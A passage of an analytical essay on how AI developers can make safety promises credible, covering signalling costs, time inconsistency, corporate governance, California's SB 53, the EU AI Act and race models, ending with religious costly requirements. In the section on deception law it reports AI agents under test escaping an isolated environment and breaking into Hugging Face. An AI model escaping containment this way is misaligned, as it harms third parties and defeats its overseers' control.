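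A cost of 10 clearly raised credibility when it was sunk or reducible, and probably did so when X had tied its hands. The evidence is weaker for instalment costs, where the difference in credibility between costs of 0 and 10 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.147$), although the difference between 2 and 10 narrowly was. Quek suggests that people discount future costs. He slightly overstates the results in his abstract, where he concludes that each mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high.

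The ranking of the four mechanisms is less certain than it looks. A cost of 0 describes the same costless threat in every experiment, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the wording differed. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost. Ratings rose most steeply for reducible costs partly because they started lowest, and at a cost of 10 they were almost the same as those for tied hands.

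These results may also not apply to AI developers, because the participants judged an imaginary threat to start a war rather than a promise to hold something back, and had nothing to lose by misjudging it. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a game for money. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but their opponents backed down just as often without it.

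### Applying the four costs to AI developers

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied the four mechanisms to AI in 2023, cautioning that a signal's credibility and clarity depend on its context and on the technology. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models, national policy statements and votes in international bodies. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. Instalment costs include both continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for chip use in data centres. Reducible costs include investments in models that are easier to interpret.

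Some of these labels depend on details that the list leaves out. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice and punish a breach; otherwise it is cheap talk. Testing facilities are partly a reducible cost if they make later promises cheaper to keep. A licensing requirement that every developer must meet does little to distinguish sincere companies from opportunistic ones, because both have to pay.

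CSET also warns that signals from the same sender can contradict each other. One example in its case study of language models is the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks that OpenAI published in March 2023. Researchers found the document useful, but CSET judged that it did less to demonstrate OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success appeared to push other companies to cut corners.

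The study contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a comparable product. It classed the delay as an instalment cost, since Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover later, and concluded that the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible. The comparison was unflattering to OpenAI, whose board at the time included Helen Toner, a co-author of the study.

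The classification is reasonable for the period of the delay, when each week of waiting cost Anthropic another week of possible sales and it could have stopped waiting at any time. Once it released Claude, the lost sales became a sunk cost. They may be evidence of what Anthropic's managers valued in 2022 and early 2023, but they gave the company no additional reason to delay its next model.

Whether the delay shows even that much depends on why it happened. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had Claude before ChatGPT came out and lost the lead in consumer AI by deciding to delay its release. He is well placed to know the reason, but he also has an interest in the more flattering explanation.

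A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic was not very interested in products. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has observed that OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on building models and did not worry about products. He notes that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT, which was already a hit. He was not discussing the Claude delay, but a company with the same habits might have left a chatbot unreleased for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic might also have lacked the computing power or staff to serve the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) places Claude's first release in the same week as GPT-4's. Claude's release was by invitation only, which is consistent with caution but also with a product that was not ready for many users.

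Hindsight is probably a bigger problem for the CSET reading. A cost is evidence of a company's priorities only if the company expected it. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", so Anthropic's managers may have thought in the summer of 2022 that they were giving up very little. By December, ChatGPT's popularity was obvious, and they had a much better idea of what they were giving up. The delay from December to March is therefore better evidence of restraint than the earlier months, although Anthropic may have spent some of that time preparing the release.

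### When the gains grow and the leaders change

Outsiders may learn little from a delay that impressed them in 2023 once the company stands to gain a hundred times more from its next model. Patell and Guest examine an extreme version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, in which the United States is about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI, meaning that it could get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Its rivals might attack first to prevent this, unless the United States can convince them that it will show restraint.

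They call one difficulty the power shift problem. A signal has to be credible for a future in which the sender is far more powerful, and a cost that looks enormous today may look trivial then. They call the other the type shift problem. In most models of signalling, the sender's type stays fixed, but governments change, and the people in them may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

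The power shift problem especially weakens audience costs, the penalties that voters, allies or other observers impose on leaders who break their word. Even in ordinary crises, the evidence for these costs is mixed. Quek cites a historical study of a dozen great-power crises that found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them, while Patell and Guest cite a recent survey experiment that concluded they can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Other governments would disapprove, but might no longer be able to respond.

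Their formal appendix models the problem as a game. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal of size $m$. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side $c$. If B does not attack, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive A gains $V_D$ by exploiting it, and a restrained A gains nothing. Exploitation costs B $V_B$, which is more than $c$, so B would rather attack than be exploited.

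If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained A will accept a cost of up to $c$, which is what it saves by avoiding the attack. An aggressive A will accept up to $V_D + c$, because it avoids the attack and also gets to exploit its advantage. Any cost high enough to stop an aggressive A from signalling would also stop a restrained one, so B cannot tell them apart. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

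Tying hands can work, though not by revealing A's type. An aggressive A will copy the signal, since the penalty $m$ falls due only if it later exploits its advantage and copying prevents an attack in the meantime. But if

$$m \ge V_D,$$

even an aggressive A does at least as well by leaving the advantage unused. B is then safe without knowing what kind of state it is dealing with. A reducible cost works under the same condition, with $m$ as a deposit that A forfeits by exploiting its advantage. The two types separate only in the odd case where an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once.

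Patell and Guest model the type shift problem by supposing that a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability $p$ before it has to choose. B then expects to lose $pV_B$ by waiting and $c$ by attacking, so it waits only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

If B would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being exploited, it will tolerate at most a 10% chance that A's intentions change.

They present this as a way the tied-hands arrangement can fail, which seems only partly right. A penalty of at least $V_D$ restrains an aggressive state too, so a change of type does B no harm. The calculation applies when B relies on A's character because the penalty is too small, or when the new leaders value domination at more than $V_D$. A change of leadership therefore undermines evidence of good character more easily than it undermines a large penalty.

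### What carries over to a company

If a developer's promise is not believed, its rivals may abandon their own restraint, and a government may impose strict controls. Like the aggressive state, an opportunistic developer wants to avoid these reactions so that it can later profit from breaking its promise. The result about sunk costs therefore also applies to developers if a safety measure costs them all the same. Suppose that avoiding these reactions is worth 10 to any developer, and that breaking the promise later is worth another 90 to an opportunist. A sincere developer will pay at most 10 to be believed, while an opportunist will pay up to 100. A sunk cost can separate them only if the same measure costs the opportunist at least ten times as much, and few safety measures are likely to have costs that uneven.

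Penalties look more promising for a company than for a dominant state. Unless its AI gives it extraordinary power, a company still needs customers, chips and staff, and courts can still penalize it. It still faces audience costs for the same reason, but some of the audience may welcome a broken promise. Shareholders who profit from one are in much the same position as the voters Patell and Guest describe, whereas employees who joined because of the promise may resign.

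A fixed monetary penalty will still deter less as the possible gains grow. In the earlier example, a penalty of 10 was enough when withholding the model cost 8, but it would be too small if withholding cost 50. Patell and Guest suggest that a state's deposit could grow with its economy, or consist of something that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. For a company, setting the penalty as a share of revenue would be a more practical way to keep pace with the gains.

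The timing of a refund also matters. If a state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can behave well until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest's most interesting answer is to keep AI chips in a country that could seize them, while their owner uses them remotely. Because the owner can still use the chips, it never needs them back, and the arrangement can last indefinitely. A developer could in principle do the same, but it would have to trust the host country not to seize the chips without good reason.

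The type shift problem may be worse for companies than for states, since a board can replace a chief executive overnight and a buyer can replace the board. Repeated signals can help, even though a single signal is weak evidence of future behavior. Patell and Guest argue that continuing diplomacy gives rivals fresh evidence about a government's aims. Similarly, if a developer has to renew its safety budget or readmit outside testers every year, new managers must either continue or visibly stop. Stopping would warn outsiders, but the warning might come too late if the managers release a dangerous model the same week.

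However, outsiders do not always need to be certain. In the type shift calculation, B attacks if it thinks the chance of aggression is 15% and waits if it thinks the chance is 8%, so a modest signal could change its decision. A regulator undecided about imposing a costly rule might be in a similar position. Several weak signals together could reassure it while the possible harm is moderate. As the harm grows, the acceptable probability falls, and the regulator will have more reason to insist on a penalty that future managers cannot cancel.

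## How a company can bind its own later decisions

A penalty that future managers cannot cancel may help the developer as much as the regulator. A company that cannot bind itself loses the benefits of promises it sincerely wants to keep, because outsiders can foresee that keeping them will later be against its interests. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but the planner will do better to abandon it later, even though the planner's goals are the same and nothing unforeseen has happened.

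Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need the dams. But once the houses are there, it makes sense for the government to protect them, and people who foresee this build on the flood plain anyway.

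An AI developer faces the same difficulty when it promises to withhold unsafe models. Suppose that being believed is worth 20 to the developer, that breaking the promise costs it 5 in reputation, and that there is an even chance of a rival catching up before the first unsafe model appears (the figures are invented). The possible outcomes are:

- The developer makes no promise and ends up with 0.
- The developer makes the promise and outsiders believe it.
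  - The rival stays behind. Keeping the promise costs 2, so the developer ends up with 18 if it keeps it and 15 if it breaks it.
  - The rival catches up. Keeping the promise now costs 30, so the developer ends up with −10 if it keeps it and 15 if it breaks it.

A developer that always kept its promise would average 4, which is better than making no promise. But if the rival catches up, the developer does better by breaking its promise, so outsiders who can work this out will not believe it. If something raised the penalty for a breach from 5 to 35, the developer would keep its promise whether or not the rival caught up, outsiders could believe it, and the developer would be 4 better off. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4 to be bound by its promise.

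Thomas Schelling emphasized this paradox in *The Strategy of Conflict*, his 1960 book on bargaining. He noted that legal textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that could not be sued would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no reason to trust its promise to repay. In another of his examples, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence, but has no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail.

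A company can bind itself by offering what Oliver Williamson, in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*, called a hostage, meaning something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. Williamson was thinking of a supplier that builds a specialised factory for one customer and fears that the customer will cancel. He pointed out that the holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it without good cause. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the plainer one, because the other side has less reason to keep her. Similarly, a developer that puts up a deposit should not make it payable to a competitor, who would then have a motive to allege a breach.

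### Promises with conditions attached

Most frontier safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, which state what a developer will do if its models reach a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky made the case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. He argued that people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. A developer that thinks the danger is remote can sign and expect the commitment to restrict it very little.

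The commitment forbids the company to go ahead without the specified safeguards, but the company's own managers enforce it and can rewrite it, so signing it reveals little about the developer. Its main advantage is that the company writes the rule before it knows how much money a breach would bring in, and anyone can later compare what it did with what it wrote. The value of that comparison depends on how precisely the rule defines when the safeguards are required, because a team eager to release a model can choose an easier test or read the wording narrowly.

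A developer can promise to hold back only as long as its rivals do. This is easier to keep than an unconditional promise, because the developer doesn't risk being overtaken by a rival that ignores the danger. However, one defector can release everyone else. If a developer has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is about 59%. The developer also has to know what its rivals are doing, and it has an interest in concluding that one of them has defected.

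The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an escape clause of this kind. It lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Those conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

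OpenAI made a much more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

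A rival's success normally makes restraint harder, but this clause would make it a reason to stop racing. However, OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI. No rival can sue for the promised help, and the company would have to make its largest sacrifice just when its investors had the most to lose. The clause is good evidence of what OpenAI's founders thought about races in 2018, but it only weakly constrains anyone now running the company.

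### Changing who makes the decision

A company can give a later decision to people who gain less from breaking the commitment, instead of fixing the decision in advance. The mildest version is to become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are under Delaware law. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its founding documents.

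This balancing duty forbids very little. Delaware's courts will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by an unsafe model cannot. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company's legal status does protect directors who want to hold a model back, because shareholders will find it harder to sue them over lost profits.

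Public benefit corporation status is also easy to give up. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies drop it with a simple majority of shareholder votes. In 2025, CNBC reported that xAI, which Elon Musk had founded as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further by giving power to people with no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, five trustees would hold a special class of shares that let them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees can replace directors who approve too many releases, but they can't veto the release of a model, so the trust is better suited to correcting a drift in the company's priorities than to stopping a single hurried decision.

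Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trustees gain power. Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether the founders and two or three large investors could together remove the trustees' powers.

OpenAI's structure involves someone outside the company, California's attorney general. The company began as a non-profit, and in December 2024 it announced a plan to restructure and give investors ordinary shares. In April 2025, a coalition of non-profits and labour groups objected in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation. The coalition asked the attorney general to halt the plan and argued that protecting charitable assets was one of his key duties. OpenAI replied in its *Response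 to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised plan go ahead that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, the agreement Bonta signed is binding and requires a committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

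On paper, these are probably the strongest constraints that any leading developer has accepted, because OpenAI can't cancel an agreement with a state official by itself. How well they work depends on the directors and the attorney general. When the restructuring took effect, the boards of the foundation and the company it was meant to control had nearly the same members. The attorney general also has to choose to enforce the agreement. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked him to examine whether OpenAI is keeping to it and whether the foundation's oversight is independent enough.

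A board's formal powers may have little effect in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit used its existing right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that tried to enforce a safety commitment against the wishes of staff and investors could face the same pressure, although this dispute was not about a particular commitment.

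### Contracts and bonds

A contract lets the other party enforce a commitment. A developer could promise its largest customers that it will not release a model without certain tests, and agree to pay them if it breaks that promise. But customers may not protect the public well, because they can agree to waive the clause if they want the new model. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the loss a breach would cause the other party. A customer who would lose little from a risky release probably could not hold a developer to a $2 billion penalty, even if both had agreed to it.

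Bonds avoid some of these problems because a third party already holds the money. Since 1977, US federal law has required companies that strip-mine coal to post a bond before they dig. The bond must be large enough to pay for restoring the land if the company doesn't. The regulator releases the money in stages as the restoration succeeds. An AI developer could post a similar bond, which it would forfeit if it breached its safety framework.

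Such a bond would be harder to design for an AI developer than for a mining company. An inspector can see whether grass is growing on a hillside, but not whether a developer ran a test properly. A mining bond can also match the cost of the repair, which engineers can estimate. To deter a developer, a bond has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking its promise, and that amount may be unknown when the developer posts the bond. A bond of several billion dollars would also favour the richest companies.

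### Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

Law can supply the penalty that a voluntary framework lacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act also bars false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

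The law firm O'Melveny explains that these developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and regularly send the state assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and the attorney general enforces the act. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

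SB 53 lets developers decide what to promise. A company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The wording appears to allow a developer to weaken a rule, release a model, and explain the change up to a month later. The act therefore does more to prevent developers from secretly breaking their commitments than from openly weakening them. It also gives them a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to breach.

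The first public accusation under the act led to a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

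The European Union gives developers less freedom to write their own rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it complies. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to adopt a framework, implement it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

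Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. A fine of that size might change a decision about a three-month delay, whereas a fine of $1 million would not. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may deter a developer more than a fine it can treat as a business expense.

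### What the law on deception can enforce

Even without a law on AI, a company that misdescribes its own conduct may be guilty of deception. The US Federal Trade Commission has used this principle to enforce privacy promises. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about who could see their information, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed a suit against Nike over the company's statements in press releases and letters about working conditions at its suppliers. A company can therefore be sued over statements outside its advertisements, at least when it makes factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy from it.

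The law on deception deals better with hidden conduct than with time inconsistency. A developer that says "we test every model for two weeks" while testing for two days has misstated a fact. If it says "we will test every model for two weeks", means it, and changes its policy a year later, it has not necessarily deceived anyone. A promise the company never meant to keep can be fraudulent, but proving this requires evidence of what its managers intended. The law also gives a cautious legal department a reason to say as little as possible, which is why the duty to publish a framework matters.

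California's suit against OpenAI will test how far this kind of law reaches. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but does not cite SB 53.

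The competition claim relies partly on OpenAI's statements about itself. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that passage doesn't specify which ones. The suit therefore uses OpenAI's assurances mainly as false descriptions of what it was doing, not as promises that the state can enforce for their own sake.

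The state could bring the nuisance claim even against a company that had promised nothing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and that the state argues the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous.

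In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also denies obstructing the investigation. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Four days before the state sued, four non-profit groups filed a broader complaint. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business.

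The financial penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI has told Attorney General Bonta that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits it made from the risky ones.

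A court order could turn a loose assurance into a duty that OpenAI cannot change on its own. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), thinks a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. He also thinks the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that.

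### Should sanctions apply only to those who promise?

SB 53 punishes developers for breaking rules they wrote, whereas nuisance law applies to everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, uses a race model to compare sanctions on all risky conduct with sanctions only on developers that agreed to be safe. The model builds on a simpler one from their 2020 paper, *To Regulate or Not*.

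In the simpler race, two developers compete for a prize. Each can work safely, or skip precautions and work $s$ times as fast. An unsafe developer has a probability $r$ of suffering a disaster and losing everything. In a short race, the prize matters so much more than running costs that we can ignore the costs. A developer's average winnings per unit of time, as a share of what a lone safe developer would earn, are then:

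| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $0$ |
| Developer is unsafe | $(1-r)s$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)s$ |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if

$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

But the model assumes that developers copy whichever competitors are doing best, and unsafe conduct can spread even when everyone would be better off without it. If half of a developer's possible rivals are safe and half are unsafe, being safe earns an average of $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and being unsafe earns $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-r)s$. Safety therefore wins only if

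$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%, and developers face a trap when the risk is between them. At a risk of 50%, for example, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.375 each, but a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them earns 0.75.

*Voluntary safety commitments* adds the agreement described earlier. Some players sign it only to cheat, and a sanction slows them down. Without the sanction, signing would be cheap talk, because breaking the agreement would carry no penalty. At a risk of 50%, a player gains by cheating against a safe rival unless the sanction slows the cheat to the rival's pace. A weaker sanction only reduces the gain.

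The paper finds that punishing all unsafe conduct can do harm when the risk is low. At a risk of 20%, two fast developers earn 0.6 each, and a universal sanction strong enough to make them act safely would reduce each developer's earnings to 0.5. Under a voluntary scheme, they refuse to sign. When the risk is higher, they prefer an agreement because each earns more if both are safe. The paper concludes that voluntary commitments with sanctions, whether from competitors or from an institution, lead to socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short race.

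That conclusion depends on who bears the harm. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but doesn't harm the public, so developers want an agreement in exactly the cases where society should want one. Suppose that at a risk of 20%, each disaster also does 1 unit of harm to the public. Speed still earns each developer an extra 0.1, but it now causes an expected 0.2 of public harm. The developers would refuse an agreement that society needs. For catastrophic risks, this is a serious reason to doubt that sanctions should apply only to volunteers.

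The sanction also has to take effect while the race is still going on. In the model, it slows the offender directly. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years, by which time the company may have trained several more generations of AI systems. An order to suspend training would be much closer to the model's sanction than a later fine would.

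### Who can amend the promise

One objection to all these devices is that whoever wrote the rule can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its own policy in 2026 (described in a later section). Some devices are much more exposed to this than others.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment in a voluntary framework | The developer | The developer |
| Public benefit status in Delaware | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A majority of shareholder votes |
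| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, by choosing directors | A supermajority of shareholders |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The attorney general | OpenAI and the attorney general together |
| Contract with a customer | The customer | The developer and customer together |
| Bond | Whoever holds the deposit | Depends on the terms, but not the developer alone |
| SB 53 | The attorney general | Legislators can repeal the act, but the developer can amend its own framework |
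| EU AI Act | The European Commission | EU legislators |

The developer, its shareholders and often its customers may all profit if the developer breaks a rule, so they cannot be relied on to enforce it. Officials and legislators usually profit less, although a state that depends on AI companies for tax revenue has some reason to be lenient.

A company can also protect a promise by delaying any change that weakens it. If such changes to a framework took effect only after a year, or only for models whose training began after the change, the company could not escape its rules as soon as a rival caught up, though it could still correct a mistake. But a board that can amend the framework can usually amend the waiting period too, so the waiting period binds the company only if it is set by something the board can't change, such as a contract or a statute.

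Developers reply that a rigid promise can do harm when knowledge changes. Suppose a company had promised in 2023 never to release a model that can discover unknown flaws in software. By 2026, it might want to give such a model to hospitals and power companies so they could fix the flaws in their systems before attackers found them. Keeping the promise would then leave people less safe. A framework may also require a test that researchers later find worthless.

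In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann studied a similar conflict in monetary policy. A government that hands control of interest rates to an independent central bank makes its promise of low inflation more believable, but the bank may respond too rigidly to an emergency. In her model, the government does best if overruling the bank carries a penalty large enough to deter it in ordinary disagreements but small enough to accept when the stakes are high.

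If overriding the promise cost 40, the developer that loses 30 by keeping it once a rival has caught up would no longer profit from breaking it. The company would still break the promise if keeping it did damage that the company valued at 100. However, the company pays the same 40 whether its reason for overriding is good or bad. If the commercial value of the next model rises to 100, the company will pay 40 to release it and may describe the decision as a response to new evidence. Someone who doesn't share in the profits would have to judge that evidence, and most of it would come from the company.

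## How religious and communal groups use costly requirements

Religious groups and communes often keep members committed for life without contracts, bonds or courts. Many rely on requirements that look pointless to outsiders. Many Hasidic men wear heavy black coats through the Israeli summer, Mormons give up coffee and alcohol, and the Shakers, a Protestant sect that reached America in 1774, gave up sex. These sacrifices produce nothing the group can use. Celibacy even deprived the Shakers of children who might have carried on the sect, yet it lasted for more than two centuries. The survival of demanding groups is puzzling because a rival group with the same beliefs and fewer rules ought to be more attractive.

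In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, an influential economic account, Iannaccone (1992) assumed that members are rational and have no special motive for religious activity, and asked whether they could still be better off in a group that made strange demands of them.

### A sacrifice that keeps free riders out

Iannaccone treated religion as a club good, a benefit that members share and from which the group can exclude outsiders. Unlike most clubs, which get worse as they fill up, a congregation gets better as it fills with enthusiastic people, because each member's singing, friendship and help in hard times benefit the others. Iannaccone called this "participatory crowding". It makes the group vulnerable to free riders, who enjoy the benefit without contributing and make the group less rewarding for everyone else.

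Enthusiasm is hard to measure, which makes it difficult for a group to identify free riders and expel them. The group can much more easily check whether members meet a visible requirement, such as wearing a prescribed hat.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a committed member values a fully committed group at 10 and a group diluted by free riders at 2, while a free rider values the committed group at 6. If membership requires no sacrifice, free riders join, and the committed members end up with 2 each. If the group requires a sacrifice of 7, a free rider would lose 1 by joining, so free riders stay away. A committed member gives up 7 and keeps 3, which is more than the 2 from a diluted group, even though the sacrifice is pure waste.

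Both people face the same cost, so the sacrifice separates them only because they value membership differently. If $V$ is the committed member's value for a committed group, $v$ the value of a diluted one and $F$ the free rider's value for the committed group, a sacrifice $s$ keeps free riders out and leaves the committed better off when

$$F < s < V - v.$$

In the example, the sacrifice $s$ has to be between 6 and 8. If free riders valued the group at 9, no sacrifice would work, because one large enough to deter them would leave the committed members with less than 1. Strict rules therefore make sense only for groups that free riders would seriously damage.

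The other half of Iannaccone's explanation is that a prohibition continues to affect how a member spends his evenings after he joins. An entrance fee of 7 would keep free riders out just as well, and the group could spend the money on something useful, but the fee would have no further effect on his evenings once he had paid it.

A simple example is a group of ten people, each with a free hour every evening. An hour given to the group is worth 1 to each of the ten, including the person who gives it, while an hour in a tavern is worth 3 to the drinker. Everyone goes to the tavern and gets 3, although each would get 10 if they all helped the group. Then the group bans alcohol, or requires clothes so odd that the other customers stare, and the hour in the tavern is worth only 0.5. Each member now does better by giving the hour to the group, and everyone gets 10. The rule makes the outside world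 less attractive, and in this example it leaves nobody worse off because nobody goes to the tavern any more. Real members still have to work and shop among outsiders, so the rule does place some burden on them.

Iannaccone extended this reasoning, which doesn't depend on religion, to fraternities, communes, political parties, work groups and families. It applies less well to people born into a group, who never had to decide whether membership was worth the sacrifices. A church that grows mainly through its members' children may therefore benefit less from strict rules than one that grows through converts.

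Iannaccone tested the model on American survey data from 1986 to 1990. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) describes how he ranked churches by how much they demanded and compared their members, allowing for demographic differences. Members of stricter churches said they attended more often, gave more and prayed more. This fits the model, but members of a strict church may be more embarrassed to admit that they stayed at home. Strict churches also demand attendance and donations directly, so the survey can't show how much a dietary rule adds.

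### Subsidies and sacrifice among ultra-Orthodox Jews

The economist Eli Berman used the club model to explain why poor fathers would choose study over paid work. *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (Berman 2000) reports that ultra-Orthodox men in Israel studied full-time in a yeshiva, a religious academy, until age 40 on average. Women in the community had 7.6 children on average, and many of the families were poor. An earlier version of the paper reported that 60% of men of prime working age were in yeshiva instead of working.

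Being able to defer military service gave young men a reason to enrol, but it doesn't explain why they typically kept studying long after they became exempt. Devotion to the texts doesn't explain this well either, because ultra-Orthodox men outside Israel, including followers of the same rabbis' traditions, seldom studied full-time after 25.

Berman argues that years in yeshiva signal commitment to a community whose members insure each other through charity and mutual aid. This support would attract people who wanted help without giving any in return, but someone who has given up twenty years of wages probably isn't one of them. The community's prohibitions also work like a tax on wages by making outside work less rewarding.

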